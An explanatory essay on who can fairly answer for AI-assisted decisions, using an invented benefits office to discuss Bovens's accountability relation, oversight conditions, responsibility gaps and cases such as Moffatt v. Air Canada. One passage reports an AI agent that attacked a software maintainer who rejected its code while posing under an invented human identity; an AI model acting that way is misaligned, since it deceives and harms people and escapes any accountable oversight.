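# Accountability for AI-assisted decisions and what a person needs before bearing it

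## What it means to answer for a decision

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a score, draft, recommendation or proposed action, and a person agrees or declines. Many organisations now make decisions this way. Employers use AI to sort job applicants, lenders use it to assess borrowers, and radiologists read scans that software has already marked. The approver is the person whose agreement turns the system's output into the organisation's decision. An approver who departs from the output overrides it.

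When an AI-assisted decision turns out badly, the person who approved it usually has to answer for it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to question it and impose consequences. An organisation can assign that duty to almost anyone by naming them in a procedure. Whether the assignment is fair depends on four conditions: the approver's knowledge of the system and the case, authority to refuse, time to review both, and competence to judge what they find.

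### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a public benefits office receives 2,000 recommendations a day from an AI system, each to stop or continue a claimant's payment. Five approvers share the work, each with six hours a day for review. The system is wrong in 5% of cases.

If the recommendations are split evenly, each approver gets 400 a day and has six hours to review them, an average of 54 seconds each. About 100 of the day's recommendations are wrong, roughly 20 per approver, and nothing on the screen identifies them. Suppose one of the wrong recommendations is to stop payment to a woman whose file contains another person's earnings. The approver agrees, the payment stops, and the woman appeals.

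| Party | Place in the example | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that built the system and supplies it | The benefits office, under their contract, and regulators |
| Deployer | The benefits office, which uses the system | The tribunal, public auditors, the minister |
| Manager | Sets the daily volume and assigns the approvers | The head of the office |
| Approver | Agrees with each recommendation or overrides it | The manager |
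| Claimant | Receives the payment or loses it | Nobody, for this decision; the office owes her reasons |
| Tribunal | Hears appeals and can restore a payment | Higher courts |

"Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the EU AI Act. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarizes how the Act divides oversight duties for high-risk systems. The provider has to determine suitable oversight measures, and the deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

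### Accountability as a relation

Much of the research on accountability for algorithms uses a definition that Bovens, a professor of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a narrow definition because the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", covering anything from efficiency to integrity.

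The claimant's appeal contains every part of this relation. The office, as actor, has to tell the tribunal what it did and why, so it produces the recommendation, the earnings record and the approver's agreement. The tribunal, as forum, can question that account, for example by asking whether anyone checked that the earnings were hers. It then rules, and it can restore the payment. The actor may be an organisation, as here, or an individual. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system cannot be the actor because it cannot do what institutions expect of those they hold accountable.

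Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes an actor who must answer from one who volunteers information. Consequences need only be possible, so a forum that hears a good account and does nothing further has still held the actor to account. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to impose them, and because forums can also reward actors.

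This definition excludes transparency and control, which can be mistaken for accountability. Publishing the system's error rate on the office's website would be transparency, which helps a forum but does not oblige anyone to answer to one. The daily volume the manager sets is a form of control because it steers the approvers in advance without requiring anyone to justify anything. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions later will often behave differently beforehand.

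An actor commonly faces several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, which tend to apply different criteria. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, treats the standards of judgement as a separate element of the accountability relation. This is useful because the same conduct can satisfy one forum and be indefensible in another. A manager who judges by volume will be content with an approver who clears all 400 files. If the approver simply agreed with everything, about 380 of her decisions would be correct, but the tribunal hearing an appeal judges a single file against benefits law.

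The claimant has limited standing to hold the office to account herself. Bovens doubted that clients and interest groups were full forums, because they often have no power to judge or sanction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes people who contest AI systems as asserting that standing themselves when they demand explanations, remedies or institutional change. Those above them may comply, bargain, deflect or refuse. A claimant who writes to the office is in that position. Her appeal gives the demand force because the office must answer the tribunal.

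Forums also face the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with this. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own part. The tribunal holds the office to account as a body, and the manager can then hold the approver to account within the office. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate because it judges people by their actual contribution rather than their formal position. He gives the example of the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where it matters a great deal whether someone ordered the secret accounts, condoned them or merely processed data. Formally, the approver agreed to stop the payment, but her actual contribution may have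 been only to glance at a screen and click.

### Tasks, liability and blame

In everyday use, "responsibility" refers to several relations, and one can hold without the others. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes being a cause of an outcome, having the tasks and duties of a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible.

Doing the work means carrying out tasks that contribute to the decision. A clerk may assemble the earnings records without having to defend the decision at the tribunal, while the head of the office may have to defend a decision on a file she never opened. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same distinctions to safety-critical systems, includes compensation, legal orders and punishment under liability, and notes that a person can be vicariously responsible without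 having contributed causally. So the law may require the office to compensate the claimant even if nobody who worked there did anything blameworthy.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone is a fitting target of praise or blame, and causing harm is not enough to establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that she deserves blame. Some philosophers use "accountability" to mean a kind of moral responsibility, liability to moral sanction, while Bovens uses it to mean a social arrangement.

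That arrangement can exist even where blame would be inappropriate. Bovens's definition does not require that the actor knew what she was doing or could have acted otherwise. If the manager questions the approver, finds her account inadequate and disciplines her, this counts as accountability even if she had no means of spotting the mistake. To call this unfair to her, one needs a view about when people deserve blame.

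### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each is necessary and together they are sufficient. The control condition requires that the person acted with adequate freedom or control, and the epistemic condition requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing.

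The entry explains the epistemic condition with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Four kinds of awareness seem to bear on whether John is to blame, and each has a counterpart in the benefits office.

- *The action.* If John took the button for a light switch, he did not know that he was starting a treadmill. An approver might likewise think that her click sends a file on for further checks when in fact it stops a payment.
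- *Its moral significance.* Some philosophers require a belief that the act is wrong. For others it is enough to be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as that it will take money from someone entitled to it.
- *Its consequences.* Many writers ask only what the person could reasonably have foreseen. On the more permissive view the approver need not have foreseen this claimant's particular hardship, only that someone would suffer some.
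- *The alternatives.* On one view, nobody is blameworthy who believed that no other course was open. An approver who thinks that the software will not accept a refusal has that excuse, though some philosophers reject this requirement.

Ignorance excuses only if it is not itself the person's fault, on the usual view.

Philosophers also disagree about whether forgetting excuses a person, which matters for fast, repetitive review. Suppose the approver learned in training that the system sometimes attaches earnings to the wrong person, but does not think of this at the 300th file of the day. Some philosophers hold that only beliefs consciously present at the time count, so she acted in ignorance. Others reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy. The second view is more plausible in ordinary cases, but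 less so where an employer has arranged the work so that forgetting is to be expected.

Control is often understood as the ability to do otherwise, a view Harry Frankfurt challenged in 1969 with the following case. Jones decides to do something. Black, who wants him to do it, stands ready to intervene if Jones wavers, but never has to. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics question whether the case removes every alternative without assuming determinism. Frankfurt later said his point was that we can know an action was unavoidable without knowing what brought it about.

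In an office version of Jones's case, the manager would quietly have reissued any payment stop that an approver refused. An approver who read the file carelessly, wanted the payment stopped and agreed is in Jones's position, and the hidden fallback is a poor excuse. If she instead saw the mistake but agreed because she knew that refusing would achieve nothing, her position is different, since her lack of power explains what she did.

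### What effective oversight adds

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to people who supervise AI systems. The researchers, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the view that oversight exists mainly to mitigate risk. They give four conditions under which a person can be relied on to do that.

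- *Causal power* is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. For software that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard its output and report problems might be enough. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an instruction that everyone ignores by default.
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. It need not be complete.
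- *Self-control* means that the person can decide for any course open to her and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it. So can a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role: the person wants to mitigate the risks and gives due weight to other people's interests. A racist who supervises an admissions system and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour could have everything else on the list.

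Sterz and colleagues claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. They adopt a definition, inspired by earlier work on responsibility in computing, under which a person is morally responsible for some aspect of the world if and only if she meets those three conditions with respect to it. An effective overseer meets the same three conditions and also has fitting intentions, which gives them their slogan that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

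This conclusion follows by definition, so someone who rejects the definition need not accept it. A philosopher who thinks that blame requires a belief that the act was wrong would want more than "sufficient knowledge of the decision situation", unless that phrase already includes moral knowledge. Frankfurt's case suggests that the definition may also require too much, since a person with no power to change the outcome may still deserve blame for willingly bringing it about. Sterz and colleagues also say that their account is not a blueprint for legal responsibility. It still works well as a practical test for approvers, because it ties responsibility to a particular thing. The approver may be responsible for letting the mistake through if the claimant's file showed a stranger's date of birth beside the earnings, but she is not if the only sign of it was in a database that she cannot open.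 More than one person can be responsible, so a deployer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control over the same risk is responsible for it too.

The conditions describe an overseer's position rather than her results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on this work but judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

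### How the scheme fits the four conditions

Knowledge, authority, time and competence overlap with the scheme of Sterz and colleagues but don't match it item for item. Their scheme describes a person's state at the moment of decision. An organisation can give or withhold most of the four conditions beforehand, so they are easier to check when someone asks whether it was fair to hold the approver to account.

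Knowledge corresponds closely to epistemic access. Authority is close to causal power, but being permitted to override a decision is different from being able to. The office's rules might allow overrides while the software has no way to enter one, or the software might have a working override button that the manager forbids anyone to use. Sterz and colleagues also distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. An override that would get the approver reprimanded seems to be real in their sense, so she could have causal power without being free to use it without penalty.

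They leave competence out on purpose, because a competent person is, roughly, someone who knows what to do and is able to do it, and the other conditions already cover both. They add that someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if she can be effective at all. Competence is still worth listing separately for approvers, because a deployer can test for it before appointing anyone, but nobody can check in advance what an approver will understand about a particular file.

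None of the four conditions corresponds to fitting intentions, and none should. A forum may fairly blame an approver who has the knowledge, authority, time and competence to decide well but, out of indifference, approves files without checking them properly. If good intentions were a precondition of accountability, her indifference would excuse her. Accountability can also affect intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention, but that an approver who must file a report after each override may stop making overrides she doubts she could justify.

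Time fits the existing frameworks least closely. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a feature of the working environment and connect it mainly with epistemic access, since a person with a few seconds to react may not learn enough. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, when the chance to override lasts only an instant. It affects self-control less directly, through exhaustion, which they list separately as a threat to both self-control and epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues likewise count available time among the organisational factors. For the approver, time should be a separate condition. She could know the system thoroughly, have full authority to refuse and have years of experience with benefits claims, and she would still average 54 seconds a file because the manager sets the daily volume.

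## Why accountability cannot pass to an AI system

If an approver with 54 seconds for each file cannot fairly answer for the result, the benefits office might suggest that the system should answer instead. People who reject that idea often quote a page, supposedly from an IBM training course, which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

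The evidence for that origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image first appeared online in a February 2017 Twitter post. The person who posted it said it came from internal training in 1979, and later said a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times and found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, so the page may well be genuine, but there is now no way to check.

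The first half of the line is easier to defend than the second, which does not follow from it. A manager could let a computer decide and then answer personally for the decision.

### The argument in steps

1. An accountable actor can give reasons that bind it, answer a forum's questions about them, and bear consequences if the answers are poor.
2. Present AI systems generate explanations, but the explanations do not bind them and they bear no consequences.
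3. So a present AI system cannot be the accountable actor.
4. An organisation that owes an account of its decisions goes on owing it until someone able to give that account takes over the duty.
5. So when an organisation lets an AI system make or shape a decision, the duty to account for it stays with the organisation and its people.

The argument starts from Bovens's definition of accountability and adds that the reasons an actor gives must bind, meaning that the actor has to stand by them afterwards. If the head of the benefits office tells the tribunal that payments stop above a certain level of earnings, claimants who earn less can hold her to that rule, and she is in trouble if she made it up for the hearing.

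A large language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning when asked, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that this account has no necessary connection with the truth. If a tribunal finds the account false, nothing happens to the model. The office that used the model has to repay the claimant if the tribunal orders it to, and the model's provider loses a customer if the office cancels the contract.

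Masley argues the reverse in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He suggests that when people say a computer can't be accountable, they mean that nobody can socially punish it, and punishment is only a means to an end. If the end is better behaviour, computers have the advantage, because people can monitor them closely and correct them far more invasively than they could correct each other. He has a point, since an office that finds its system attaching earnings to the wrong claimants might fix the fault overnight, which it could not do with a careless clerk. But someone still has to decide that this was a fault, repay the claimants and tell the tribunal why nobody noticed earlier. Masley is describing control, and people can have excellent control over a system even if no one answers for its past decisions.

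The fourth step is easy to overlook, but it is needed because the first three show only that the system is not accountable. They do not rule out that nobody is. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case close to this, in which an agent running on the open-source agent software OpenClaw attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its proposed code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the agent was the only actor anyone could point to. Whoever set it running presumably owed the maintainer an explanation, but no forum could ask for one.

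The benefits office is in a different position because it owed claimants reasons before it bought any software. Letting a junior clerk decide would not have released it from that duty, even though a clerk, unlike software, can appear before a tribunal. The fourth step is plausible for duties that exist independently of the technology. It does not create a duty where there was none, or help a forum find an actor who is hiding.

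### Companies are not people either

Courts and regulators routinely hold companies to account, even though a company has no body to imprison and feels no remorse. It is therefore unclear why an AI system should need a body or remorse to be accountable.

List and Pettit give the philosophical basis for this objection in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get the evidence needed to judge its options, and has the control to choose between them. In their view, a well-organised group can meet these conditions through its procedures, sometimes reaching a judgement that few of its members share. None of the conditions requires a biological body, so an AI system might one day meet them too.

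The objection defeats any argument that only human beings can be accountable, but it weakens the argument above much less, because companies satisfy the first step and present AI systems do not. A company binds itself by signing contracts and making admissions in court. It answers questions through officers whom a forum can summon. It owns assets that a court can take, and the loss gives its shareholders and managers a reason to run it differently. A company with no people in it could not respond to a judgment.

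Lawmakers gave companies legal standing, so an objector can ask why they should not do the same for machines. Nguyen and colleagues treat being accountable as an institutional status, like being a company director. An institution confers that status on those it expects to perform the role, and expertise alone is not enough. On this view, a legislature could declare an AI system accountable, but the declaration would not enable the system to do what accountable actors do.

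### Electronic persons and accountable AI

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, the Parliament saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

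An electronic person could pay damages only if its owner or an insurer supplied the money. Claimants might then recover from a fund without proving that anybody was at fault, but compulsory insurance could provide the same benefit without creating a new kind of person. People could also use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). For example, a benefits office could put a modest sum into its system's fund and tell claimants to take their complaints to the system.

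Making an AI system an electronic person, even a well-funded one, would settle only who pays. Someone else would still have to explain the decision and change how the office makes the next one. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) adds a final stage to Bovens's definition of accountability, in which the forum's judgement and sanction should lead to changes in the system.

Kun's example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job candidates. The auditors checked, among other things, whether the company correctly tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which harm occurs if one group's hiring rate falls below 80% of the most successful group's rate. Company staff helped the auditors with the code. The sanction was publication of the findings, and the company had 30 days beforehand to address any negative ones. The auditors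 questioned only the company, never the software. Kun's "accountable AI" therefore means AI for which a responsible party answers, and his account supports the non-transfer argument, despite what his title might suggest.

An organisation can still owe people an explanation for a decision after losing the means to give one. The Houston school district used a proprietary algorithm to rate teachers by their students' test results, and relied on the ratings for dismissals and merit pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached a rating, so the district could not give teachers the reasons it still owed them. It took about a decade and a lawsuit by the teachers to end the software's use there.

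### The responsibility gap

The office can owe an account even if nobody deserves blame, and some philosophers think AI can cause harms that are nobody's fault.

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. He argues that we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they control it, and that control requires being able to predict what the machine will do. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, so nobody then has enough control to be responsible. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

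Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, each of which could appear in the benefits office.

- *The culpability gap* is Matthias's problem: a claimant loses her payment and nobody is to blame.
- *The moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer understand and explain their own conduct to one another. An approver cannot tell a colleague why she agreed with a recommendation.
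- *The public accountability gap* concerns citizens who cannot get an explanation from a public body, because its officials do not have one.
- *The active responsibility gap* concerns prevention. An engineer may know too little about benefits claimants, or feel too little obligation to them, to look for the errors that would hurt them.

No single remedy closes all four gaps. More explainable software might narrow the public accountability gap but leave the engineer as indifferent as before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the system and the organisation together, so that as a whole they respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

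Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that some harms caused by machines are blameless, as some accidents are, and that when blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

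This reply works well for the benefits office. A manager who knows the system's error rate can predict roughly how many wrong recommendations will arrive each day, even though nobody could have predicted that the system would confuse this particular claimant with a stranger. She also chose the volume that leaves approvers so little time to find the errors. Matthias's argument applies only when the harm was not foreseen, and the office foresaw roughly how often this kind of harm would occur.

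The reply is weaker when the kind of failure is new. Reed and colleagues consider agentic AI, which chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal that a person sets. They note that regulators might compare such a system to an employee, whose actions a firm has always answered for, but they find the system harder to predict because it does not reach decisions as people do. Knowledge is also split along the supply chain, since the company that builds a model knows its limitations but not how others will use it, and the firm that uses it may not know those limitations. Someone can be indirectly blamed only if they knew enough or should have, and sometimes no one meets that condition.

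Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), suggest filling the gap by agreement. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, even without any causal link to its actions. The prestige of the office would compensate them for this "blank check". Ministers sometimes do something similar when they resign over mistakes they had no part in. But the arrangement is a poor model for a benefits approver, who gets no prestige from her post and may have had little choice about the terms.

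Danaher would welcome some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he considers decisions in which every option does some serious wrong, such as who gets the last bed in intensive care. People who make these choices can suffer badly from guilt and blame, and he argues that delegating some of the choices to machines could spare them. The argument is little help to organisations that merely make mistakes. Stopping the wrong woman's payment is not a tragic choice, because the office could have avoided it by reading the file properly.

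### A loss even when the system is right

Arguments about responsibility gaps usually begin with something going wrong, but Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to handing some decisions to an AI system even when it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She means high-stakes decisions made by people who already have duties to those affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor choosing a patient's treatment.

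Susienka's argument relies on "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as human moral agents. She thinks this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which means endorsing the judgment for this particular person, aware of how it will affect that person's life. In her view, an AI system can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. She thinks a judge who only reports the system's output doesn't bear that weight either, so the defendant is not given this respect, even if the sentence is correct. She adds that decision-makers who stop making such judgments become less capable of making them and feel less responsible for their society.

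Susienka doubts that keeping a person in the process with the power to override the system is enough. Such people face psychological and institutional pressure to agree with the system, and they are still distanced from the people they decide about. Her argument therefore counts against many approvals that look acceptable on paper. For example, if the system correctly recommends stopping a payment and the approver accepts without reading the file, the outcome is right, but nobody has considered what it will do to the claimant.

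The argument is less convincing where human decisions are worse than the AI's. Susienka says that a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That is too strong, because experienced judges and doctors also generalise from earlier cases, and a patient can reasonably want to know her odds. A claimant might also prefer a correct decision from software to a mistaken one from a sympathetic person. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer it, and that the public should decide where the limits lie. Her remaining objection is a moral one to be weighed against accuracy and speed, and she thinks it is strong enough in some cases to justify a right to a human decision.

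### How the law treats the question

Courts have had few chances to consider whether an AI system can be held accountable. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and Air Canada refused the reduced fare.

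Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not need to find an employee at fault. The claimant, Moffatt, received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a claimant can recover damages from a company even though its chatbot is not a legal person.

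English lawyers have reached a similar view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, consulted on a draft statement in January 2026 and published the final version on 7 July. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement's position hardly changed between the draft and the final version.

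According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. The taskforce's statement describes the law as it stands, so it does not contradict a 2018 book by one of the statement's drafters, Jacob Turner, which Nguyen and colleagues list among proposals to place liability on AI systems themselves. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's finding that, in cases like Moffatt's, a business cannot avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information.

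Under the statement, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This exception raises Matthias's problem again. Freshfields says that strict liability for defective products, which needs no proof of fault, probably applies only in narrow circumstances, mainly where AI is built into a physical product. Otherwise, if nobody was at fault, the victim has nobody to sue and bears the loss, since the AI system is not liable either.

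The statement is not binding, and it would not settle the benefits claimant's case because it excludes the use of AI by public authorities. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, notes this exclusion in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Public bodies and companies also answer to forums other than courts. In October 2026, OpenAI had to answer to an Australian parliamentary hearing for what its agent had done.

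### The organisation and the person it names

None of this shows that the approver should answer for the decision. Whittaker explains, for example, that under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's failures, because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using it. Suppose that software misreads a scan, a radiologist at a private hospital approves the reading, and the patient sues. If the patient relies on vicarious liability, she must prove that the radiologist did something wrong, even if the hospital pays.

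She could also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for instance in how it tested the software or how many scans it assigned to each radiologist. Some organisations owe duties they cannot delegate. An NHS trust, for example, cannot escape its duty to a patient by blaming the developer of a defective tool. In either case, the hospital or trust can be liable even if the radiologist did nothing wrong.

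The approver does not become answerable merely because someone must answer for the decision and the AI system cannot. The organisation was already answerable, and its managers may have had far more influence over the result. Reed and colleagues make the related point that if staff at a regulated firm start to rubber-stamp an AI system's suggestions, the firm is responsible for countering this through training and organisational processes. A firm that instead names an approver and leaves the process alone has found someone to absorb the blame, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

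The benefits office owes the claimant an account because it decides on her payment, and using AI does not change that. But the office's approver can fairly answer for the decision only if she had the knowledge, authority, time and competence to make it. The office remains accountable even if it gave her none of these.

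## What the approver must know

The benefits approver knew that the system made mistakes, but to be fairly held accountable for this one, she needed some way of knowing that the earnings in the claimant's file belonged to somebody else. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026), how much a person has to understand depends on what she has to answer for. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their roles without knowing the same things about it. Someone who approves individual recommendations needs to know six things.

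### The parts of knowledge

First, the approver must know the facts of the case. She gets these from the claimant's file, what the claimant has said, and any records she can open herself. Without them she has nothing to compare the recommendation with, so she can only agree with it or guess.

She also has to know what the output means, which the provider's instructions and the office's training should explain. Even a simple score can be easy to misread. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives the staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the software produces it. Two models estimate, for each child named in the call, the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the chance that someone will call about the child again. The software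 converts each estimate into a rank from 1 to 20 and displays the highest rank that any child has on either measure. A 20 may therefore mean only that one of three siblings is unusually likely to be the subject of another call. It is not a probability of abuse, and it does not mean that the caller is right.

The third part is the evidence behind this particular output. A good display links the recommendation to the records that produced it. If the benefits approver can see that the system relied on one earnings record, she can open that record and notice that it has a stranger's date of birth. Otherwise, she has to search the whole file without knowing whether it contains a mistake.

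Fourth, she needs the system's error rate for this kind of case, because it can differ greatly from the average. Suppose 50 of the approver's 400 daily files belong to claimants who share a name with someone else in the earnings database, and 16 of the day's roughly 20 mistakes are in those files. The error rate is then 32% for those 50 files and just over 1% for the other 350. An approver who knows only the average has no reason to check those 50 more carefully. The provider can supply figures from its own tests, but only the office can find out how the system performs on the office's claimants. It could do this by checking a random sample of decisions. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper but would miss everyone who wrongly lost a payment and never appealed.

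She should also know what information the system did not use. The provider can list the inputs, and the office's staff can tell her what else they have received, such as a letter that arrived yesterday. The Allegheny score is based on administrative records, so it doesn't reflect what the caller has just said. If she doesn't know about these gaps, she may assume that the system's output already accounts for the letter or the call, and leave it out of her own judgment.

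Finally, the approver must know what will happen once she approves, because otherwise she cannot judge how sure she needs to be. The deployer's procedures should spell this out. Approval may stop a payment that night, or it may send a letter that gives the claimant a month to object. In Allegheny County, when a worker "screens in" a call, a social worker visits the family and then decides whether to open a case.

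### Knowing how the model computes

The approver does not need to know how the model turns its inputs into an output. She can notice a wrong date of birth, for example, without knowing anything about neural networks. Zhu and colleagues argue that people can understand a subject without knowing every detail of how an AI system generates its results. People still need to know what the results mean and to have evidence that the results describe the world.

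Even an approver who understands exactly how the model works may not know whether its recommendation is right. Suppose an engineer from the provider, who knows the model perfectly, works a shift as an approver. If the file contains someone else's earnings, the model may calculate exactly as she expects and still recommend the wrong thing. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a large linear model that displays all its weights. The weights faithfully show how the model reached its answer, but nobody could practically use them to check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person verify the answer.

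If a model that diagnoses lung cancer from scans highlights a mark outside the lung as its evidence, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, since a model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then a doctor who rejects the diagnosis either makes a mistake or has to start over. Knowing how a model works is more useful to the people who debug it, audit it or decide whether to buy it. The benefits office needs access to someone with that knowledge, but that person does not have to be the approver.

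### When checking is easier than producing

An approver can add something without redoing all the work only if checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but once the AI has drawn a route, a person can follow it to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. She can accept the good routes quickly and spend her effort on the bad ones, so the pair may do better than either alone, even if the AI is the weaker of the two.

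A valid route through a maze proves that a way out exists, but a route that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails, since another may exist. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, a single route isn't enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld conjecture that the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each exit.

Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show that it relied on his age and criminal record, and the judge can confirm that both are correct. This doesn't verify the prediction, because what he will do depends partly on things that neither the judge nor the software can observe. The judge has to make her own prediction and then decide which to believe.

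The same system can produce some outputs that an approver can check against the record and others that they can't. Given the record, an approver can usually verify "These earnings belong to this claimant," but they can't verify "This claimant is likely to commit fraud" in the same way. An office that requires the same check for both is asking its approvers to do something they can't do for the second.

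Fok and Weld found support for their view in earlier research. In five of the 29 experimental tasks in their table, the explanations let people verify the answer. Those five were also the only tasks in which explanations clearly helped people working with AI do better than either did alone. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known.

### Experiments on explanations

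Many researchers once expected that people would catch more errors if the AI explained its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the experiments supporting this had used AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree would have looked like an improvement. They recruited 1,626 online workers and chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

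On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which the average does not show. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

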